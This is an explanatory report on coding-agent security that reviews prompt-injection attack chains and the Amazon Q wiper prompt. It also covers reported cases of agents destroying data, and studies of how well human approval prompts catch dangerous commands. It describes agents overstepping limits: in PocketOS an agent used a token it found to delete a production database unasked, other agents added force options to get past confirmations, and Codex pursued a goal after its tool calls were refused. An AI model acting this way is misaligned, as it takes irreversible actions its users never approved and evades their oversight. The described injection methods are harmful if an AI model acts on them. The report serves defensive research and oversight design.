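In *Takedown*, Lee and colleagues examined whole attacks as well as individual checks. Four of the eight agents were extensions for VS Code, and the other four were editors or standalone applications. The paper does not name them because some vendors were still working through the researchers' reports. The researchers recorded the messages between each agent and its model, sent requests designed to trigger each tool, and watched how the settings changed. They also studied the agents' code, which was public for five of them. To test the file tools, they tried absolute paths, relative paths and links to locations inside and outside the project.

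Three agents read files outside the project without approval, and one of these also wrote there. Lee and colleagues reported 15 security issues to the vendors. They give two causes, missing or weak rules and coding errors, but do not count the issues under each. Going by their descriptions, the split is close to even. Eight look like errors in checks that the vendor had intended to make:

- five in how the agent broke a command line into its parts
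- one in how it compared a command with the list of allowed ones
- two in which the model could call a tool that should have been disabled

The remaining seven seem to come from missing rules. For example, one agent fetched any web page without approval, and one let the model overwrite the settings for its tool servers. One or two could go in either group. Lee and colleagues left findings off their list if the vendors considered the behavior intended. Only one of the three agents that read outside files is listed for doing so, which suggests that missing rules made up more than half of all the researchers' findings.

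They then combined the issues into complete attacks that needed no approval from the user and worked with the agents' default settings. Five agents ran commands of the attacker's choice, and four sent out files from anywhere on the machine. The researchers describe three of these attacks in detail:

- **Settings file.** The user had the agent fetch a web page with planted text. The agent changed the project's settings to switch off approval and then ran a command, as in Rehberger's attack on Copilot.
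- **File name.** The planted text was in the name of a file, inside code that the project had borrowed from elsewhere. The agent automatically sent the model a list of all file names. In this product the model itself stated whether each command needed approval, and the planted text told it to answer no.
- **Outside file.** The user had the agent read an issue. The agent then opened a file in the home directory that contained an access key, and the key left the machine in the address of an image in a diagram.

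The three attacks used actions that the product allowed: editing project settings, letting the model decide what needed approval, reading files outside the project, and loading images from any server. None of them needed an error in how the product checked paths or parsed commands, so fixing the eight coding errors would not have prevented them.

The study shows that these attacks can work, but it does not measure how often a model follows the planted text, and the products have changed since 2025. Some vendors rejected findings, arguing that the user starts the attack by asking the agent to read something. Lee and colleagues reply that searching the web and downloading a repository are normal tasks for a developer.

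## How destructive commands come to be suggested and run

Coding agents can delete data as well as leak it, either by following an attacker's instruction or by mistake. A destructive command deletes or overwrites data in a way that is hard or impossible to undo. Most are routine, as when developers remove old builds, empty test databases or shut down servers they no longer need. The same command does harm if it runs on the wrong folder or database, and its text often doesn't show which one it will affect.

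### Attacks and mistakes look alike

In July 2025 an attacker slipped an instruction to wipe computers into Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build system had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

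The added code would have started Amazon's command-line agent and prompted it to produce commands that wipe the machine and the user's cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). Unlike in ordinary prompt injection, the extension itself would have supplied the instruction. The prompt described the deletions as system "cleaning", according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), and its targets included cloud storage, virtual servers and user accounts.

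No user had asked for any of this. A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS says the attack changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS revoked the credentials and released a clean version, 1.85.0. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times in total, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). That figure is not the number of users who received the altered version.

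If the code had worked and the agent had stopped for approval, the developer would have seen delete commands described as a clean-up. An agent that picks the wrong target during a real clean-up produces the same kind of approval prompt. The prompt doesn't show the text that led the model to propose the command, so the developer can't tell whether an attacker is behind it.

Four large losses made public in 2026 had no known attacker. All four involved Claude models, but Claude Code was also the most widely used agent in JetBrains' survey. Users of other vendors' agents have reported similar losses. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro describes losing a whole database while the agent was trying to reset an administrator's password. The public cases can't show how often agents cause such losses, because nobody knows how many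 losses went unreported or how many deletions agents carried out correctly in the same period.

### One bad target in a list of good ones

*The blast radius principle* describes a clean-up list that could have destroyed a developer's home folder. *The blast radius principle* (2026) is an article about checking commands before they run, and its example is easy to transfer to Ana, whose project is in /home/ana/shop. She has half finished reorganizing the project and asks her agent to clean it up. The agent proposes three delete commands with seven targets between them:

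| Target as written | Where it is | What Ana would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| packages/ | /home/ana/shop/packages | The project's old packages, if they really are old |
| lerna.json and tsconfig.json | /home/ana/shop | Two settings files |
| tests/, patches/ and plan/ | /home/ana/shop | Three folders left over from the reorganization |
| ~/ | /home/ana | Everything in her home folder |

If Ana approves, the shell replaces "~" with the path to her home folder, /home/ana, before it starts the delete program. One option makes the program delete folders and everything in them, and another makes it skip confirmation prompts. The operating system allows the deletion because the files belong to Ana. She loses her documents, her SSH keys, the shop project and her other projects, and none of it goes to the trash.

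The bad target can get onto the list without an attacker. According to the article, the Bash shell leaves "~" unchanged in some positions, such as after an equals sign in a program's option. A program that takes it literally may then create a folder named "~" inside the project. An agent that later lists the project's contents could reasonably class this folder as clutter and add it to the clean-up command, where the shell would read "~" as Ana's home folder. An attacker could get the same line onto the list by putting it in a README. In both cases, Ana would see the same text after six reasonable targets.

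Coding agents have deleted users' home directories. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the directory for a temporary backup. In another case, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a variable collision, in which a program uses one variable name for two different things.

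A program could reject Ana's last target by checking that every path is inside the project. It would still accept packages/, which may contain work she needs. *The blast radius principle* tested such a check on a folder named "valuable" inside the project, and the check accepted it. That was the correct result, because the check can only determine where a folder is, not whether the developer wants to keep it.

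### A copy that led back to the originals

In September 2026 a developer working on Windows lost 48,218 files to a clean-up that targeted the right folder. The project was software that analyzes historical stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer told Claude Code to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten jobs this way without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

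An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions that led to the live files. A junction is a Windows entry that looks like a folder but leads to another place on the disk, much like the symbolic links in Ana's project. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the script followed the junctions and deleted the files it found there, but left the junctions in place.

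The script ran for 103 seconds and had finished by the time the agent reported that it had broken something. It deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. It also damaged the project's Git folder. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore the files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on another server.

The developer had asked for a new mirror, and the agent wrote and started the script to make room for it. A person reviewing the script would have needed to know about the junctions to see the danger, and its stated purpose of deleting an outdated copy gave no reason to suspect them. The account is based on the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of files.

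### A live database used as scratch space

Most companies keep at least two versions of a system, a production version that customers use and a test or staging version where developers can break things safely. The same command can empty either version's database, depending on the address it uses. That address is often stored in a settings file or an environment variable, so it may not appear in the command itself.

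On July 28, 2026, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure destroyed a developer's production database. The task was to rework a website's comparison pages, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database, hosted by Supabase, and let the agent run commands and repair its structure on its own.

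The agent used Prisma, a database management tool that records each change to a database's structure in a file called a migration. To make the comparison, Prisma replays the project's migrations in a disposable second database, called the shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation. The agent had given Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

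Prisma therefore reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of migrations. The site lost its user records and reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and the settings for 21 comparison pages. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

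The developer had given the agent broad permission in advance, so nobody approved this command. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the command, `prisma migrate diff`, sounds like a harmless comparison, and the only sign of danger was a database address after one of its options.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of this loss, but all three come from one developer's Reddit post. The mechanism is better supported than the loss. Madden, who leads the team that develops Prisma, quotes its documentation's warning that using the same address for both databases could delete all the data.

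### Options that switch off confirmation

Many database tools require a person to confirm before they delete anything, but agents often run them in a mode where nobody can type an answer. According to Madden, older versions of Prisma then stopped with an error message that included the option for skipping the question. One such option was `--force`. Another was `--accept-data-loss`, which made Prisma ignore warnings about lost data.

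These messages were meant for people writing automated scripts, who could decide whether the option was safe. For an agent trying to make a command succeed, the message supplies the next step. Madden says this explains how a request to change one field in a database ended with 87 deleted tables. The project's .env file contained the address of the production database, and the tool did not check for this.

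A developer who approves the repeated attempt sees the same command with one more option at the end. That option may allow more than the developer expects. In the older tools, it allowed any data loss the command caused, without a list of the affected tables.

Madden says these losses are really failures of the tools, not the agents. His article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no reset command, so he has a reason to stress what tools can fix, but he is also describing a weakness in his own company's product. Since version 6.15, when Prisma detects an agent, it has refused to run its most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents.

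### Infrastructure plans, renaming and the wrong record

Terraform is a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud servers, networks and databases to match a written description. It records what it has created in a state file, along with each resource's label in the description. Before it acts, it can print a plan of everything it would create, change or delete.

Renaming a resource's label in the description can cause Terraform to delete the resource. Suppose Ana's description labels her database "main", and she asks an agent to make the labels clearer. The agent changes "main" to "orders". Terraform's state file still contains "main", which is no longer in the description, so the plan is to destroy that database. The plan also includes creating a new, empty database, because "orders" is in the description but not in the state file.

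The edit changes one word in the file. The plan lists the deletion, but Ana could read "one to add, one to destroy" as Terraform's way of carrying out a rename. Terraform can't determine from the edit that both labels refer to the same resource, so to keep the database, the agent would have had to add an entry stating this.

The state file itself was the problem in February 2026, when the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, his platform for online courses. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter alexeyondata. He was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he put them in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

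The deletion came about in several steps:

1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated everything as missing and began to create duplicates.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command. He then told Claude Code to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. While the agent worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources.
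4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform's production systems. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent then had trouble deleting the duplicates individually and proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. It argued that this was cleaner, because Terraform had created the resources in the first place.

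Grigorev found the argument logical and did not stop the command. His timeline calls it an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform skipped its own confirmation as well. The platform lost its servers, its network, a database with two and a half years of homework and projects, and the automatic backups.

Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it after 24 hours. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He had to pay for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

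Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The account is Grigorev's own, and he takes the blame. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he teaches Terraform in his courses. He saw a command with "destroy" in its name and let it run, because the justification was correct for the state file he thought was in use.

### Scripts that fetch their content when they run

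A developer can read every file in a project and still miss a harmful command, because a script can download it later. Researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN program demonstrated this on June 25, 2026, with a repository that contained no malicious code, according to Cyber Security News' *New Claude Code Attack Allows Attackers to Take Full Control* (2026).

In the demonstration, Claude Code tried to set up the project, got an error message that named a setup command as the remedy, and ran that command. According to SecurityWeek, the setup command started a script that looked up a text entry in the domain name system and executed the text as a command. That command connected the developer's machine to the attacker, who could then type commands on it with the developer's rights. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code had also used a domain name lookup, but to send a secret out.

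The attacker can change the text entry at any time, so the repository may pass an inspection and later deliver something different. The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* points out that the files contain nothing malicious for scanners, human reviewers or the agent to find. An approval prompt would have shown only a setup command for a project the developer wanted to set up.

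The agent followed an error message here, as agents did with Prisma's force options. Following error messages is a large part of programming, so an agent that refused to do it would be of little use.

Criminals already use repositories of this kind. Microsoft (2026) investigated a campaign against developers that, unlike the 0DIN test, compromised real machines. The repositories contained several different starting points, all of which led the developer's machine to fetch and run the attacker's JavaScript.

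An attacker can also hide part of a command already in the conversation. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) confirms that planted text could lead Amazon's assistant to run certain commands without asking the user first, and that invisible characters could obscure some of those commands.

### PocketOS: a token found in a file

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, found an access token in a file and used it to delete the production database. Nobody had planted an instruction for the agent to follow. Most of the known leaks, by contrast, involve an attacker who wants to take a token off the machine.

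PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging system. The agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

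The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database. The request took nine seconds. Nobody at PocketOS had asked for the deletion or approved it, and Railway's programming interface required no confirmation beyond the token.

Accounts of the incident disagree about the token and the backups. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls the token an AWS key and says the agent went looking for the backups afterwards. Crane says that it was a Railway token and that the request that deleted the database also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also identifies a Railway token. Crane and Abdelwahab are the better sources, since Crane was the customer and Railway received the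 request.

Crane and Abdelwahab differ on why the token was so powerful. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and he says that Railway gave every token full rights and gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or project, but admits that the easiest token to create had more access than the work required. Either way, the token could delete his company's data, although Crane thought of it as a tool for managing domain names.

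Railway's dashboard let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's help forum, a Railway employee had already explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging system. It also quoted a rule in its instructions that prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused its action, but this one fits the facts, because the agent had been working in staging and the volume belonged to production.

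PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars that the system no longer had on record, and Crane spent Saturday helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive said the company recovered the data 30 minutes after he and Crane got in touch. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another location, and neither the agent's request nor the token had reached them.

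Railway has since changed its programming interface so that users can undo deletions there for 48 hours too.

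## The view that developers should approve each risky action

On this view, an agent may propose a deletion, a web request or a change to a live system, but the developer must see and approve the tool call before it runs. Claude Code worked this way by default for most of its history. In March 2026, when Anthropic introduced automatic review, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still called approval of every file write and shell command "a safe default". The drawback was that a developer could not start a large task and walk away.

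### Why a person should decide

The developer knows things that the files don't show. Only Ana knew whether her half-finished reorganization still needed the packages/ folder that her agent proposed to delete. An agent can often make a good guess from the files and the conversation, but if it guesses wrong, its next steps will build on the mistake. Ana can compare each proposal with what she meant.

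An approval prompt also gives a person the chance to stop an action before it does damage. The request that deleted the PocketOS database took nine seconds, too little time for anyone watching the agent's output to step in, and a review of the finished code would have come later still. In November 2025 GitHub published a rule that the agents it hosts may not start an irreversible change without a person involved. Copilot's coding agent, which works on GitHub's servers, can open a pull request but cannot commit directly to a project's main branch. The project's build and test jobs don't run on that pull request until a person has checked the code and started them. GitHub also tries to remove invisible characters from an issue before the agent reads it, so that the person who assigned the issue has seen the same text as the agent.

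Another argument for approval concerns responsibility. If a developer assigns an agent to an issue that a stranger wrote, it may be unclear who gave the order. On the pull request, GitHub attributes the work to both the agent and the person who started it. Anthropic tells users in its documentation that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." An employer can ask a developer why they approved a deletion and change how the team works afterwards. A model's explanation of its own action, as in the PocketOS case, is much weaker evidence than the developer's answer.

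Companies that are removing approval prompts still keep some for the riskiest actions. In the August 2026 article announcing automatic review as the default, Anthropic still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. It also lists a few actions that Claude Code never approves automatically, such as deleting certain critical paths, even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks. GitHub wrote in 2025 that better models might eventually need fewer confirmations, but that for now people had to monitor the model's actions carefully.

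All of this assumes that a developer who sees a harmful command in a prompt will notice the harm.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested that assumption in 2026 in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

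The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers rarely caught commands that the automatic reviewer missed. They refused only six that the reviewer allowed, while the reviewer blocked 800 that they approved. It follows that both caught the same 137 commands and both missed 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

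Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with answering many approval prompts. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized. If it wasn't, some of the decline may come from differences between testers, because those who get through 50 prompts in a session may click faster than others from the start.

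But fatigue can't be the main explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts. They may have read the command without seeing the danger, not read it at all, or seen the danger but assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

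The best reason to doubt the 13.6% figure is that the testers had none of their own work at stake. Developers with their own files on the machine would probably look harder. But the true rate would have to be much higher to justify relying on approval prompts. Developers who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still miss more than half of them.

Other features of the study also favor Anthropic's product. The company makes the automatic reviewer and published the result while explaining why that reviewer would become the default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones the testers or the reviewer would have stopped, and a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. The participants' occupation is also unclear, because the text calls them professional testers but a chart caption that Willison reproduces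 calls them "paid developers". Willison still accepts the main point, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but notes that the automatic reviewer missed 11%.

Requiring more than one approval helps less than one might expect. The Copilot attack would now trigger two prompts. If developers refused each prompt at the testers' average rate, and the two answers were independent, they would stop the leak about one time in four.

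### Approvals in daily use

Claude Code's users do have their own work at stake, and Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, and a perfectly attentive developer would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. But when most commands are safe, a developer gains little by reading each prompt. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous and reading a prompt properly took 20 seconds, a developer would spend more than five hours reading for every danger caught.

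Users respond differently to plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. They reject 39% of them. A plan covers the whole task in ordinary language, so developers can compare it with what they wanted. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a developer may just dislike the design. Still, they show that people read the agent's proposals when they know the subject.

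Many users have also arranged not to see the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic gives these further figures:

- 5% allow any shell command.
- Another 43% allow an interpreter, such as Python or Node, to run anything it is given.
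- 62% of users have clicked "Don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permissions.
- 25% of interactive sessions start in that bypass mode.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those with allow-rules. Either way, a rule that allows Python is nearly as broad as one that allows every command. Someone who creates such a rule to stop prompts about running tests also approves every Python program the agent later writes.

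Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to this use of their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and 2.4% of those with automatic review, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the users had chosen their own modes and may have been doing different work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the harmful actions an allow-rule let through without a prompt.

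*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For example, a prompt to run a project's setup script with Python looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

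The 0DIN demonstration relied on a setup command of this kind. A developer who reads every prompt carefully can still approve such a command, so keeping developers rested and disciplined will not solve the whole problem.

### What developers say they check

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, bots and rushed responses. They found that 64% of developers often approve some type of action without close review, and they also looked for groups who were more careful.

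Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. With a sample of this size, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the odds were still about 2.8 times as high for the first group after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported approving actions less carefully than others did, for six of the seven types of action.

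Approving a familiar command without studying it can be reasonable. The survey also had no questions about allow-rules. It can't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but it gives no evidence that warnings and training will be enough.

In the same survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This matches the high rejection rate for plans. The best-supported part of the argument from intent is that people are good at noticing when the agent is doing the wrong job.

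Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people answer permission prompts. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same habits were common. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

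Developers explained why in the interviews. One said that approval prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test the result and release it. A third had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A program that learned from the third developer's clicks would infer that they wanted everything allowed.

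The volunteers in this study may have had stronger views about permissions than most developers. Even so, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' 13.6%. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, but it is also easier for people to believe they read prompts than to catch a risky one.

### Read access looks harmless

Salerno and colleagues also asked which requests people were more willing to grant. Nearly everyone (98.1%) said they were more likely to approve read-only access, while 69.2% were less likely to approve deleting files. Root access, which gives control of the whole machine, was something 56.1% would never grant.

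That ranking makes sense for someone worried about losing work, because an agent can't delete a file by reading it. It makes much less sense as protection against theft. The Copilot leak began when the agent read a file containing the user's GitHub token.

In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A developer can follow both preferences only if they know, when the request appears, which files are sensitive. They may well recognize an .env file, but they are less likely to remember which of their tools keeps a token in an ordinary-looking configuration file. Claude Code also normally reads files inside the project without a prompt, so the developer may get no request to refuse.

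The next chance to stop a leak is when the agent tries to send the data out. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers approved access to the internet and connected services without close review more often than any of the other six types of action. A developer may therefore approve the read because it changes nothing, and then approve the web request because agents look things up all the time.

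### Why another experiment found many more refusals

People in a second experiment from August 2026 refused harmful actions far more often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, including sorting email, booking a ride to the airport and tidying up travel plans. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

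One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. The two studies differed in almost every respect that could affect attention:

| | Anthropic | Yan, group approving every action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people without software backgrounds |
| Their job | Complete coding work | Supervise the assistant |
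| Harmful or unwanted actions | One in a session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description, with the amount or recipient |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The frequency of unwanted actions probably has a large effect on whether people keep checking for them. Participants in Yan's study saw a questionable request every two or three prompts, which gave them reason to keep looking, while Anthropic's testers could answer dozens of prompts without seeing one.

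Yan's participants also knew what to look for. Their instructions were to make decisions as the assistant acted, as if supervising a new assistant. Before starting, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, several of which described an action the user "didn't ask for". Some of these examples closely resembled the actions that came later. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had a coding job and no hint that the study was about approvals.

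The severity of the actions can't explain the difference. Adding $12 of travel insurance is much less serious than a clearly dangerous command, yet people refused the insurance far more often. But they could understand the insurance. They also completed 94.1% of the required actions, so they weren't refusing everything. Given a readable description and a reason to pay attention, people without technical training could tell most wanted actions from unwanted ones.

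No one has run an experiment to separate these causes, for example by showing developers one dangerous command among 100 but describing it in plain language. Anthropic's setup is closer to developers' daily work, because harmful requests are rare and the developer is busy with something else. So 13.6% is probably the better guide to ordinary use, though it may be too low.

Yan also found that 22 of the 34 people refused when the prompt said that the assistant would read recent bank transactions. Salerno and colleagues' respondents overwhelmingly preferred to grant read-only access in general. The groups aren't comparable, but "read-only" describes what happens to a file without showing the user what someone could learn from it, which is clear from "your bank transactions".

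### Deciding in advance

Yan mainly tested whether people do better if they write rules beforehand. A second group of 35 set one rule (allow, ask first or never allow) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. A third group of 44 relied on a model that approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the user.

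The group that wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreach actions, 97 of 245 (about 40%). After adjustment, its rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that had to approve each action. The gap with the third group was about 15 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This was because most of the rules, 114 of 140, were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the user when the action came up. Users then approved two thirds of the overreach in those prompts. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

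A "never" rule on access to private information would have blocked both attempts to read private data and no required action, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they couldn't know what requests were coming. But people often changed their minds when they saw a request. In 56 cases, someone in this group had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action, set the rule to "ask" anyway, and was then prompted to approve that action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

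The study is limited because it concerns personal assistants, not coding agents, and nothing in it affected real money or accounts. Yan also later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, though the result was similar in the original random sample. Even so, the study identifies a weakness in "ask" rules, which are a popular compromise. Such a rule protects users only as well as they answer the next prompt. People in all three groups, including those who blocked the least, reported a strong sense of control.

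### The defenders' reply: fewer and clearer prompts

People who favor approval can accept these findings and blame the prompts. They can argue that developers get too many requests, and that most requests show a command when they should show its effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) supports the second complaint. In the products it surveyed, most approval prompts showed only a raw command on a single line. The most informative displays were written plans and diffs, which show the lines of a file that will change. But products used plans for whole tasks and diffs for file edits, and they explained shell commands the least.

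In some cases, developers have to judge the hardest commands themselves. Anthropic says that in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about any shell command it can't fully analyze, even if an allow-rule covers part of it. Asking is safer than running the command, but a busy developer may not be able to fully analyze it either.

Wu and colleagues found one habit that went with closer approval. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review:

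- reading secrets and other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or regulated data
- changing production systems and their settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may instead simply do both, but general caution is not an obvious explanation because careful code review overall made no clear difference. The link is still tentative because it comes from a search through 76 combinations of habits and actions. Six showed a reliable relationship, and one of those was in the opposite direction, with people who consulted documentation approving reading secrets with less review.

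One proposal is therefore to make other approvals look more like diffs. Wu and colleagues suggest previewing which files or services an action will touch and what it will change. Salerno and colleagues would also show whether and how the developer can undo it. Ana would then see "delete your entire home folder, 212,000 files, no backup" instead of a tilde and a slash at the end of a list. Grigorev's experience with Terraform fits this idea. A long list of new resources made him stop the program, but a bare command to destroy everything did not.

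Previewing one action at a time may not reveal a leak, because reading a file and opening a web page can each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval screen for this problem. The screen restates what the user wanted, tracks where the data came from and shows what the pending action would do in combination with earlier ones. In the Copilot case, such a screen could warn that the web request would send out a token the agent had just read. The screen was associated with fewer unsafe approvals, better understanding and faster decisions than a log containing the same evidence. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the study was too small to establish how much the screen changed approval rates.

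There is less evidence that cutting the number of prompts is enough by itself. Yan's third group made only ten decisions, because the model had handled eight harmless ones, yet it blocked 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for the group that made all 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help in a long coding session. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures suggests that they could. But 17% is also roughly the most that preventing fatigue could achieve if the prompts themselves stay the same.

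Clearer prompts would also make it fairer to hold developers responsible for what they approve. Anthropic told Wiz that the user had approved the edit, but the prompt had named only the link. Developers can reasonably be expected to answer for a decision only if the prompt described what was about to happen. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of respondents worried that they would have to answer for code they only partly understood or no longer thought of as their own.

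Refusals need to be clearer too. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that Codex stopped asking for approval after several refusals but carried on with the task. The developer couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Refusing one tool call doesn't forbid the goal behind it, and an agent that looks for another way may be doing what its makers intended. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for "not this action" and "don't try to get this at all", though the second would still need something to enforce it.

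Previews also have a technical limit. A program can show exactly what a file edit will change and count the files in a folder before deleting them. But it can't generally predict what a script will do without running it, especially if the script downloads its instructions as it runs. The most accurate prompt for such a command would state that its effects are unknown.

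## The view that the model should refuse planted instructions

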